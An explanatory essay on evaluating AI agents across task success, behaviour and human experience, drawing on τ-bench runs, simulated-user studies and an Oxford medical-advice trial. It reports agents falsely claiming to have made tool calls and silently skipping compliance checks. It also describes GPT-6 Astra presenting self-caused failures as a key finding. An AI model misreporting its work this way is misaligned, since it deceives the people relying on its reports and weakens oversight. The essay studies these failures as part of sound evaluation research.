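# The case for evaluating AI agents on task success, behaviour and human experience together

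## What it means to evaluate an agent on several dimensions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, acting on an environment or talking with people. One agent may look up an airline booking and move it to another day; another may read through a software project, edit the files and run the tests. Researchers and developers mostly rank agents by task success, meaning whether, or how far, the agent had reached the required result when the run ended. Evaluating an agent on several dimensions means measuring its behaviour and the human experience as well. Behaviour covers how the agent worked and interacted along the way, including the rules it kept, the questions it asked, the risks it took and the errors it repaired. Human experience covers what the interaction was like for the person, including their satisfaction, their trust, and the time and effort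 they spent.

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the software around the model, which developers call the harness, as a loop. In each round, the agent takes in an observation from its environment, retrieves relevant stored information, proposes an action, checks that action against rules and carries it out, which changes the environment for the next round. The action is often a tool call, a structured request to another program such as a booking database. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the harness and the model together.

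### Runs, records and scores

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of the run's observations, actions, tool calls, messages and final state. Evaluators need to check the final state separately because an agent's messages can misreport it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent tells the customer that the booking went through, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

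In Xu's notation a benchmark has $N$ tasks, and for each task $i$ a checking procedure returns $s_i = 1$ for success or $s_i = 0$ for failure. The headline figure is the average:

$$\text{SuccessRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

A trajectory with dozens of messages and tool calls adds a single digit to this sum, and two runs that pass the same check count the same however the agent got there. Xu considers one success figure insufficient for agents and proposes eighteen measures. They include the rate of policy violations and the rate at which a human supervisor had to step in, but no rating by the person the agent served.

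### Who can judge what

A program is well suited to checking task success when the result leaves a trace that code can read, such as a changed row in a database. It can also check some behaviour, such as whether the agent verified a customer's identity before issuing a refund, and count turns and seconds, which reflect part of the time and effort the customer spent. Anthropic's engineers describe such checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes a form that the check's author did not expect.

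A reader of the record has to judge whether an explanation was clear or a refusal was reasonable. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) calls for evaluating an agent as "a behaving system", and several of the failures it lists need this kind of judgement, including drifting away from policy, refusing too much and recovering badly after an error. The reader may be a human expert or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores a trajectory or transcript. An LLM judge can work through far more material than a person can, but its verdicts vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises calibrating it against human experts. Readers also catch faults in the test itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, analyses transcripts as well as pass rates, partly because a bug in a test can make an agent look less capable than it is.

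Only the person served can report what the interaction was like for them, since an expert who reads the transcript afterwards did not have that experience. But customers don't see the agent's tool calls, so they can leave the chat satisfied about a change the agent never made. Many tests replace the person with a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer or colleague. If that model also rates the conversation, its rating is a prediction of human experience, and someone has to check it against real people.

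### Two versions of an airline agent

Suppose an airline has two versions of a customer-service agent, and customers ask each to move a booking to a later flight. Version A usually makes the change, but it skips a required confirmation and makes customers repeat details they have already given. Version B fails more often, but it asks when a request is unclear, reads the change back and waits for a yes, and explains what it is doing.

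Both versions are invented, but the rule that A breaks and the scoring problem are real. The rule comes from the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, which requires the agent to list the details of any change to the booking database and get the user's explicit confirmation before making it. In its predecessor, *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) gave a run full marks if the final database matched the one correct end state and the agent's replies contained the necessary information. They conceded that full marks might be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful episode, since an agent could process a return without the customer's confirmation and still receive them.

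The confirmation is the customer's last chance to catch a wrong date. Whenever A understood the request correctly, skipping the confirmation did not harm the booking, so a check of the final database cannot detect the omission. But B is not clearly the better agent, because a customer who has to fly tomorrow gets little from a clear explanation of why the booking has not been changed. *PARADISE*, a 1997 paper by Walker, Litman and colleagues that presents a framework for combining such measures into one, opens with a related choice between reliable and quick dialogues in spoken train-timetable systems.

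### The distinction in usability research

Usability researchers had separated getting the result from what it cost and how it felt well before anyone built agents on language models. The standard ISO 9241-11, from the International Organization for Standardization, first appeared as guidance for office screens. ISO (1998) measured usability by how far people achieved their goals, what resources they had to spend and how satisfied they were. The second edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), widened the scope to systems and services and gave the three components these definitions:

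- Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals".
- Efficiency is the "resources used in relation to the results achieved", where typical resources are time, human effort, costs and materials.
- Satisfaction is the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the thing meet their needs and expectations.

ISO reviewed this edition in 2023 and confirmed it as current. The standard treats usability as an outcome of use by specified people with specified goals in a specified setting, and expressly not as an attribute of the product. On that view, version A has no single level of usability, since a clerk who rebooks flights all day and a first-time flyer may get quite different results from it. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, a recent framework for testing agents, accounts for such differences by using both expert and non-expert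 simulated users.

Effectiveness corresponds roughly to task success, and satisfaction to human experience, as does efficiency when the resources are the person's own time and effort. Behaviour has no counterpart among the three. This is understandable because the standard was developed around tools, whose users choose most of the steps. An agent chooses the steps itself, and may break a rule or take a risk without the user ever finding out. The closest equivalent in the 2018 edition is a separate outcome, avoidance of harm from use, which also covers people other than the user.

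### The argument in premises

The case for measuring all three dimensions rests on four premises.

1. Task success, behaviour and human experience each matter to the people an agent serves.
2. They can come apart: an agent can do well on one and badly on another.
3. A score for one does not reveal the others.
4. What evaluators measure shapes what developers build.

If all four claims hold, an evaluator who reports only task success omits things that matter and gives developers a reason to neglect them. The claims are empirical, but a recommendation based on them also requires the value judgement that evaluators should measure what matters to the people served when the burden is manageable. Few would reject that judgement outright, and much of the disagreement is about the burden.

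In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) collected 91 files of standing instructions that software engineers at a global technology company had written for a coding agent. Besides working code, the engineers wanted the agent to follow the project's conventions, present a plan for approval before carrying it out, ask when stuck and leave unrelated code alone. The engineers wrote these instructions for daily work, so the files are probably better evidence of what matters to users than survey answers, although they come from one company and from people who cared enough to write rules. Some of the instructions, such as running tests before finishing, also help the agent succeed at the task. The files therefore show that engineers care about behaviour, but not how much they care about it for its own sake.

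A few real cases are enough to show that an agent can do well on one dimension and badly on another. Venkatesh (2026), in *Interaction Readiness*, describes a university student who gave an AI tutor some notes and asked it to turn them into a short personal response to a documentary for an assignment. The agent wrote a polished text, ready to hand in. It followed the request and nothing in the answer was unsafe or obviously false, yet it did the work that a tutor should have helped the student to do. The student may well have been delighted, in which case the experience was good even though the behaviour was not. In a hand-scored sample of fifty conversations, the agent misjudged what a tutor's role permits more often than it got this right. These scores are readers' judgments on a new scale, on which five trained raters agreed about 75 percent of the time. Venkatesh calls accuracy and interaction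 quality "independent dimensions", but the sample can establish only that either can fail without the other, not how closely the two are correlated.

Showing that one score does not reveal the others takes more than a few cases where they diverge, because success could still be a good guide to the rest if such cases were rare. This is a question of *construct validity*, which means whether a measure captures what it is said to measure, here whether a success rate captures how good an agent is. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) scored three agents on 62 tasks, with separate scores for the quality of the outcome and the quality of the execution. Codex led on both, with 82.07 out of 100 for outcome and 86.05 for execution. DSH and OpenClaw nearly tied on execution, at 81.90 and 81.87, but scored 78.41 and 76.00 on outcome. A reader who saw only the outcome scores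 would have ranked the three agents correctly on execution but overestimated the gap between DSH and OpenClaw.

*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) states that "What we measure shapes what we build", though its review of 84 papers counts what researchers measured and does not trace what developers then built. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls benchmarks the "iron rule" of machine learning because researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing score. Anthropic's guide warns that a team that tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's own team therefore added questions that the model should answer from memory. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning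 Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists the general form of this worry, Goodhart's law, among the standard criticisms of benchmarks. The law warns that a statistical measure becomes less trustworthy once people compete on it. A satisfaction score would be open to the same pressure as a success score.

### The case for a single success score

A single success score is easy to collect, easy to compare and hard to dispute. Yao and colleagues put their effort into writing tasks for which policy and the customer's wishes allow exactly one correct end state. A program can then score the agent by comparing two databases, without human judgments, which they regard as subjective and noisy. One number also makes it quick and simple to compare many models. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) acknowledges this advantage but warns that a single metric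 gives only one projection of a model's performance. The score is hard to dispute because a program can check whether a reservation exists, while raters can disagree about an agent's tone.

Scoring behaviour also introduces errors. Anthropic's engineers found that tests which prescribe an exact sequence of tool calls are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's author had not foreseen. They advise that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. This is a good reason not to score every step, but it applies less to a rule like the airline's confirmation, which protects the customer whatever route the agent takes. The engineers also recommend grading interaction quality for agents that talk with people.

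A single score may also be more informative than its critics allow. Researchers found that models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, as on the far larger ImageNet, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that ImageNet rankings transfer well to many other datasets. These findings show that accuracy on one dataset can predict accuracy on another, but they give little reason to expect accuracy to predict courtesy. Usability research is more relevant because it compares different kinds of measures. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) cites earlier work that found an average correlation of only about 0.2 among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, but its own analysis found evidence of one general quality behind the objective and subjective measures.

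*Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability an Exaggeration?*, an essay on the same dispute, distinguishes between *reflective* and *formative* constructs. In a reflective construct, the parts are signs of one underlying quality, so researchers expect them to rise and fall together. In a formative construct, the parts jointly make up the quality and need not correlate. A good measure of success can therefore stand in for much of the rest if an agent's quality is reflective, but if it is formative, an evaluator who drops a part is measuring a different quality.

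Jafari Meimandi and colleagues answer two of the practical objections. The first is that measures of human experience are too subjective. They reply that this subjectivity reflects the user's experience, which determines whether people adopt a system, and that standard questionnaires for trust and workload already exist. The second objection is that more metrics slow development. They reply that a small core set adds little overhead and can catch problems early. The first reply seems right, because a customer's report of frustration isn't unreliable just because frustration is subjective. Whether the second reply holds depends on how often a team has to test the agent with real people.

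One could keep a single score by building the rule into the definition of success, so that a run counts only if the agent made the right change and got the customer's yes beforehand. Anthropic's guide describes this kind of scoring, in which a run passes only if every grader passes it. Version A would fail most of its runs under this scoring. Computing it would still require measuring behaviour, and the score would leave out what the customer thought of having to repeat the details.

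## How interactive test environments differ from fixed test sets

In a fixed test set, also called a static benchmark, the evaluator writes every input in advance, and the system's answers do not affect later inputs. In an interactive environment, what the agent meets next depends on what it did before. For example, an airline agent that searches for flights on the wrong day gets a list of flights for that day, and the mistake may come to light only if the agent reads the date back to the customer. Testing whether the agent waits for the customer's approval also requires a customer who might refuse, which a list of questions with correct answers does not include.

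### Evidence and judgment

Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, describe any evaluation as a mapping from evidence to judgment:

$$E: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the evidence the evaluator accepts, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible judgments, such as scores, rankings or a pass or fail, and $E$ is the procedure that turns the evidence into a judgment. With a fixed test set, the evidence is usually one answer per question, and the procedure compares that answer with a reference answer or a list of criteria. A question about an airline's baggage allowance suits this format because it contains everything the system needs, and whether the answer is correct doesn't depend on how the system answered the previous question.

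An interactive test environment gives the evaluator a whole trajectory to judge, so someone has to decide which of its many properties count. Suppose two agents end with the same correct booking, but one of them cancelled the reservation by mistake and then restored it. An evaluator could treat the two runs as equal, mark the second one down for the risk, or give it credit for the repair. Xuan and colleagues point out that a benchmark that records trajectories but scores only final success supports a different claim from one that measures risk or recovery.

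They call a setting interactive only if it meets three conditions. The system must work in a loop with something outside itself, such as a tool, a user or another agent. What it encounters next must depend at least partly on its earlier behaviour. And that dependence must matter for the judgment. The number of turns doesn't matter. If an evaluator writes all twenty of a customer's messages beforehand, an agent that forgets to ask for the travel date will still receive it in the sixth message, so the dialogue is a fixed test set. Tool calls don't qualify if they are only hidden computation, as when a model uses a calculator to work out an answer. Nor does a model that drafts, criticises and rewrites its own text, since nothing outside it responds. A short task with one tool call can qualify if the result changes what the agent faces next.

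Xuan and colleagues also sort interactive benchmarks by what the agent interacts with and what the evaluator judges. The agent may interact with tools and digital environments, users, other agents, or a changing mixture of these. The evaluator may judge task success, the quality and efficiency of the process, recovery from errors and disruption, or safety and social competence. Most of the prominent benchmarks they selected judge task success, and few judge recovery. Many evaluators, then, have already done part of the extra work of measuring behaviour, because they collect the evidence they would need to score it, but they make little use of that evidence.

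### One run of *τ²-Bench*

The customer-service benchmark *τ²-Bench* shows what an interactive test environment consists of. Its airline part has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read the database, six that change it, and a written policy several pages long. One rule forbids changing the flights in a basic economy booking, but the tools don't enforce it, so the agent can break it.

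The simulated customer has private instructions. In one task, the customer wants to book the same flight as on an earlier trip and add a second passenger. It will drop the second passenger if the price exceeds $500, and it will pay only with a travel certificate. It also has general instructions to reveal information gradually, invent nothing and end the conversation once it has reached its goal. The agent therefore learns about the $500 limit only if the conversation gets that far.

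In the telecom part, the simulated customer has tools too, thirty functions that read or change the settings of a mock phone. In one task, a program switches on the phone's airplane mode and dislodges its SIM card before the conversation starts. The customer, John Smith, knows only that the phone has shown "No Service" for hours.

In the published run, the agent asks for identification, finds the account by phone number, and asks whether airplane mode is on. The customer calls a function that reads the phone's status and replies that it's on. The agent asks him to switch it off, which he does, but there is still no signal. The agent asks about the SIM card, hears that the phone doesn't recognise it, and tells him to take it out and put it back. The signal returns and the customer ends the conversation. A program then checks that the phone is connected.

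A fixed question could ask for the common causes of lost service, and a model that listed both faults would get full marks. In the run, the agent also had to find out which causes applied to a phone it could not see and keep troubleshooting when the first repair didn't work.

### What a run can reveal

*τ²-Bench* measured how much difficulty the customer adds by also running its telecom tasks without one, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and direct control of the phone. When the agent had to guide a customer instead, success was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini. Both models date from 2025 and their scores are out of date, but the comparison is still useful because the faults and repairs were the same in both conditions. A test without the customer would have overestimated how well these models could help one. Agents also tended to do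 better with a simulated office administrator who was used to phones than with a simulated retired librarian who was easily flustered.

A trajectory can also show that an agent's report is false. In tests across finance, healthcare and code generation, *Human-on-the-Bridge* found agents that claimed to have logged or updated something when they had never called the tool, and agents that silently skipped mandatory compliance checks. The author works for the company behind the testing software and has an interest in finding such faults. But a program can check these findings without relying on anyone's opinion, by looking for the calls in the record.

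Interactive testing can raise an estimate of a model's ability as well as lower it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, describes work in which conventional scoring substantially underestimated models on tasks that require repeated probing. A model that cannot answer immediately may still be able to choose a useful next step, and a fixed question does not measure that ability.

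### What interaction costs

A single change in wording by the agent or the user can change the rest of the conversation, so evaluators have to repeat runs. *τ²-Bench* ran every task four times, even with the models set to vary their output as little as possible. The share of tasks that an agent solved on every attempt fell as the number of attempts rose. *Human-on-the-Bridge* used ten runs of fifty turns for each configuration and reported the median.

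Small task sets add to the uncertainty. The airline part has only 50 tasks, so each is worth two percentage points. If the tasks are treated as independent draws from a larger pool, a success rate of 56% on a single pass has a standard error of about seven points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

Two agents that score five points apart on one pass may be equally good.

Cost is less of an obstacle when the test conversations are short. One pass through all three parts of *τ²-Bench* cost about $40 with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the simulated user. Longer tasks cost more, and Xuan and colleagues warn that some smaller research groups cannot run interactive evaluations because of the long runs, the stored trajectories and the work of judging them.

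Results also depend on details of the set-up that a headline score leaves out, such as which tools the agent may use, how often it may retry and how the environment resets between runs. The choice of tasks matters even more. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated new tasks for the same three domains. They used more varied sequences of tool calls, made the simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative, and planted misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wanted. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the original tasks but between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new ones. Because the tasks and the customers changed together, their separate effects are unknown. Even so, a high score on the original tasks was a poor guide to performance on harder ones in the same domains.

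An agent trained in an interactive test environment can learn the habits of the simulated user. This is harder to detect than a model having seen the answers to a fixed test set, because the agent really does get better at the test.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's training. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and varied only the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The assistant that practised with the role-playing model earned higher rewards during training. Yet when 283 people compared assistants, it beat its untrained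 version only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant that practised with the model trained on human messages won 58.1% of the time.

The role-player's assistant also did much worse when Suh and colleagues paired it with the other simulated user. Developers can run the same check with little extra effort by keeping one simulated user out of training and using it only for testing.

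### How closely simulated users resemble people

A simulated user can fail to follow its instructions. Human annotators who read *τ²-Bench* conversations found errors by the simulated customer in 47% of the airline sample, 40% of the retail sample and 16% of the telecom sample. Most of these errors did no harm, but in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations respectively, they made the task impossible. Some failures counted against an agent are therefore the simulated customer's fault. The developers attribute the lower telecom figures to the mock phone, which limits what the customer can do and report.

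A simulated user can also follow its instructions faithfully and still not act like a person. To check whether it does, researchers have to put people in its place. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Simulation* with 18 retail tasks from *τ-bench*. They ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from never solved to always solved. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

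Seshadri and colleagues measured the mismatch with an adapted calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

For each level of difficulty $i$, the formula takes the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users, and weights it by $w_i$, the share of the human conversations at that level. For American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. Comparing only the overall averages would have missed most of this error. The agent succeeded with 45.2% of the Americans, and the simulated average was 50% by design because the six levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 100%. The simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks, where its success rate with people was 30.8%, and overestimated it on tasks of moderate difficulty.

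Part of this error is probably due to chance, because the same five simulated runs seem to have been used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent that solves a task one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row. Some tasks in the "never solved" group were therefore solvable, and the agent would have solved some of them in new simulated runs too.

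This kind of chance can't explain the differences between groups, because everyone drew on the same tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively. Among those aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. An evaluator who used only the simulated customers would have missed the disparity.

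In a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played the customer across all 165 tasks of *τ-bench*, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The researchers call this an "easy mode". Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's, while polite turns made up 15.3% of people's and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers before the agent asked.

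To compare such habits, Zhou, Sun and colleagues give each one a similarity score, where $M$ is the rate for the model and $H$ the rate for people:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

Identical rates score 100, and GPT-4o's politeness would score about 48. An overall index combines this kind of similarity score for style, information sharing, requests for clarification and reactions to errors with two other scores. These measure how closely the agent's success rates match and how closely the ratings match. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

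Some evaluators use the simulated customer's ratings in place of a person's. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. A simulated customer can therefore make an agent look better than a real customer would, both by being easier to serve and by rating it higher.

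Both studies asked people to act out a written task, which introduces a source of error. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some of the people may have misread their instructions, which real customers don't have. But real customers also leave things out and misunderstand things, and developers who learn only from simulated failures will see too little of this.

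### Whether better simulation can close the gap

Prompting the model to simulate users more realistically has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the error for some of the worst-served groups by telling simulated users to be less polite. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings, some habits became more human while the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, found that simulated searchers wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. A classifier could still tell real sessions from simulated ones after each of three changes: a terse instruction, repeated revision of the prompt, and examples of real messages. It scored at least 0.85 each time, where guessing gives 0.5. Retraining the model closed the remaining gap.

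Retraining models to act as users has its own risk. In the *τ-bench* comparison, the agent succeeded less often with the four specialised models, trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour, than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following a complicated role, and note that one of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A lower score may therefore mean either that the simulated user is more realistic or that it is failing to follow its role. This complicates a finding in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, which reports that user models trained on real conversations substantially lower the apparent performance of assistants, and treats the drop as exposing hidden weaknesses.

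No single simulated user covers the variety of real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between the two groups' ranges of behaviour. Combining pairs of simulated users with complementary habits was a first step towards closing it.

Evaluators also need a way to recognise a bad simulated user. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods on simulated users with deliberate faults. They started from real sessions in which people and agents built things such as web apps and games, then introduced ten faults, including the wrong goal, missing requirements and a readiness to approve broken work. Three existing sets of measures detected six, five and six of the faults.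 None detected a simulated user that favoured one agent, although this bias changed the agents' rankings. Their combined scores were even higher for the simulated users that approved broken work than for the normal ones. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same team designed both the faults and the measures.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions. The one that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that most resembled the real users. If an easy simulated customer adds ten points to every agent's score, every score is too high, but the ranking is still correct. We can't tell from the two *τ-bench* studies whether this happens, because each tested only one agent with real people.

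Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The evaluator should report whether the ranking stays the same. This seems a sensible way to divide the work, and it limits the cost of involving people.

### Medical advice with simulated and real patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study from the University of Oxford, compared fixed questions, simulated users and real people on the same ten medical scenarios. The researchers wrote the scenarios with the help of doctors and gave them to 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. For each scenario, participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might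 explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly search engines and health websites.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, and then repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
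|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

In the transcripts, information was lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out something the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, well below their rate when given the full text. People then often failed to pick out the relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and people's final answers were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.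 A fixed question cannot measure either loss, because its author has already selected the symptoms and nobody has to act on the answer.

Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 medical examination questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

Simulated patients came closer to the human results for naming conditions, but they did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. A regression of human scores on simulated ones gave slopes between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, and slopes all close to zero or slightly negative for conditions. A slope of 1 would mean that the two scores rise together point for point. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or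 none did.

The three models date from 2024, and the participants were imagining their symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people would benefit. A more realistic simulated patient might also have predicted the results better than theirs, which was a language model with a short prompt. But the case for testing with people does not depend on the exact figures, because neither of the cheaper methods, benchmarks and simulated patients, predicted how badly the conversations would go. The study was not especially expensive, with fees of about £2,900 for 1,298 participants at £2.25 each, though collecting the data took almost eight weeks.

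### Where a fixed test set is enough

Fixed test sets are still useful. Xuan and colleagues argue that evaluators should use interaction where it is part of the ability they are making a claim about, and that turning every test into a simulation would waste money. A fixed test set gives every system the same inputs, and anyone can repeat it and compare the answers one by one. It is the better choice for translation, classification or factual questions, where earlier answers don't alter later conditions, and it can be the right choice for an agent whose actions don't affect what it meets later. The medical examination questions in the Oxford study were a reasonable test of what the models knew, but the score was not evidence that patients could use that knowledge.

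Suh and colleagues found some support for this distinction. On a benchmark of real user requests, the assistant that had practised with the more realistic user did clearly better at creative writing, role play and editing than the one that had practised with the role-player. The difference in mathematics and coding was not statistically significant. They suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend mostly on the assistant's ability to solve problems, while open-ended tasks depend more on how it deals with the user. Coding can involve both kinds of task, since fixing a specified bug requires little conversation, but working out what a colleague wants from a new feature may require a lot.

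An airline could use both kinds of test. A fixed set of questions can show with little effort whether an agent knows that it is not allowed to change a basic economy flight, and an agent that gets this wrong needs no further testing on the point. The airline can learn only from a conversation whether the agent keeps to the rule when a customer pleads for an exception.

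## How task success is scored and what the score leaves out

Every success rate depends on a decision about what counts as success on each task. Evaluators usually compare the final state of the environment with a required state, run tests on what the agent produced, or grade that output against a rubric, a list of the qualities that good work should have.

### Final states, tests and rubrics

Keren and colleagues explain how a task writer builds a final-state check for a customer-service task. The writer drafts the customer's instructions, puts the necessary records into a database and works out a sequence of tool calls that solves the task. Running those calls on the starting database produces the target state. When the conversation ends, a program compares the agent's database with that target.

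The check doesn't measure how the agent reaches that state, including its efficiency and the quality of the interaction, as Keren and colleagues acknowledge. The *τ-bench* software can also check particular actions and what the agent told the customer, but in most tasks those checks don't count towards the main score. This matters most when the agent should refuse a request. If policy forbids the change a customer wants, the correct final state is the same as the starting state, so an agent that goes silent after the first message passes the final-state check, as does one that explains the rule and offers an alternative.

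The target can also be wrong. Researchers found dozens of invalid tasks in *τ-bench*, which an agent can fail even if it does nothing wrong. A later version corrected them. To check that their own new tasks were solvable, Keren and colleagues had a separate agent attempt each one, with the correct tool calls as hints, shuffled and with some details blanked out. If that agent succeeds, it shows that the target can be reached, but not that every other outcome is a mistake.

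Coding agents need a different check because many programs can solve the same problem. The evaluator runs the agent's program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Passing shows that the code gives the expected outputs for those inputs. The same code may still duplicate an existing function, ignore the project's naming conventions or alter files unrelated to the request. The maintainers, who decide which changes go into a shared project, could reasonably reject it. Several of the standing instructions that Dong and colleagues collected from engineers concern such faults.

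Neither method is much use for judging a chart or a research plan. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used rubrics when it tried to automate its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models were given 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The score was the share of rubric items that a model's work met. Epoch would use the same items to judge an employee's work.

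Evaluators can also compare an agent's work directly with a professional's, as the Remote Labor Index does for freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the paid professional's on the same project. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

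A pass-or-fail score doesn't show whether a failure came from the model or from the harness around it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SWE-agent, a coding system. Its developers substantially raised a model's success rate without changing the model, by redesigning the interface it used to work with the computer.

### Partial credit

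An agent that meets most of a rubric has done something, and evaluators differ on whether that should count. Let $r_i$ be the share of rubric items that the agent meets on task $i$. The evaluator can average these shares, or count only the tasks on which the agent met every item:

$$\text{PartialCredit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \qquad\qquad \text{StrictSuccess} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i = 1]$$

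The term $\mathbf{1}[r_i = 1]$ equals 1 if the agent met every item and 0 otherwise.

Choosing between partial credit and strict scoring can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent does six tasks out of ten perfectly and produces nothing on the other four, while another meets 65% of the items on every task. They score 60% and 65% with partial credit, but 60% and zero with strict scoring. A manager who wants to hand over whole tasks can do so with the first agent, but would have to repair everything the second one produces.

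Strict scoring also distorts results. If a rubric has ten items and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 35% of the time. If the chance for each item rises to 95%, the strict score rises to 60%. A modest improvement can therefore look large, and a steadily improving agent may show no progress for a long time. Partial credit is better for comparing successive versions of an agent, while strict scoring is better for deciding whether it can work unsupervised.

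In Epoch's October results, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every product if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met the easier items. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Such a report might satisfy every rubric item on format and clarity even though its main conclusion was false.

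The lack of any complete success is a little less striking given how the tasks were chosen. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove the tasks that agents can do, agents will fail more of those that remain.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

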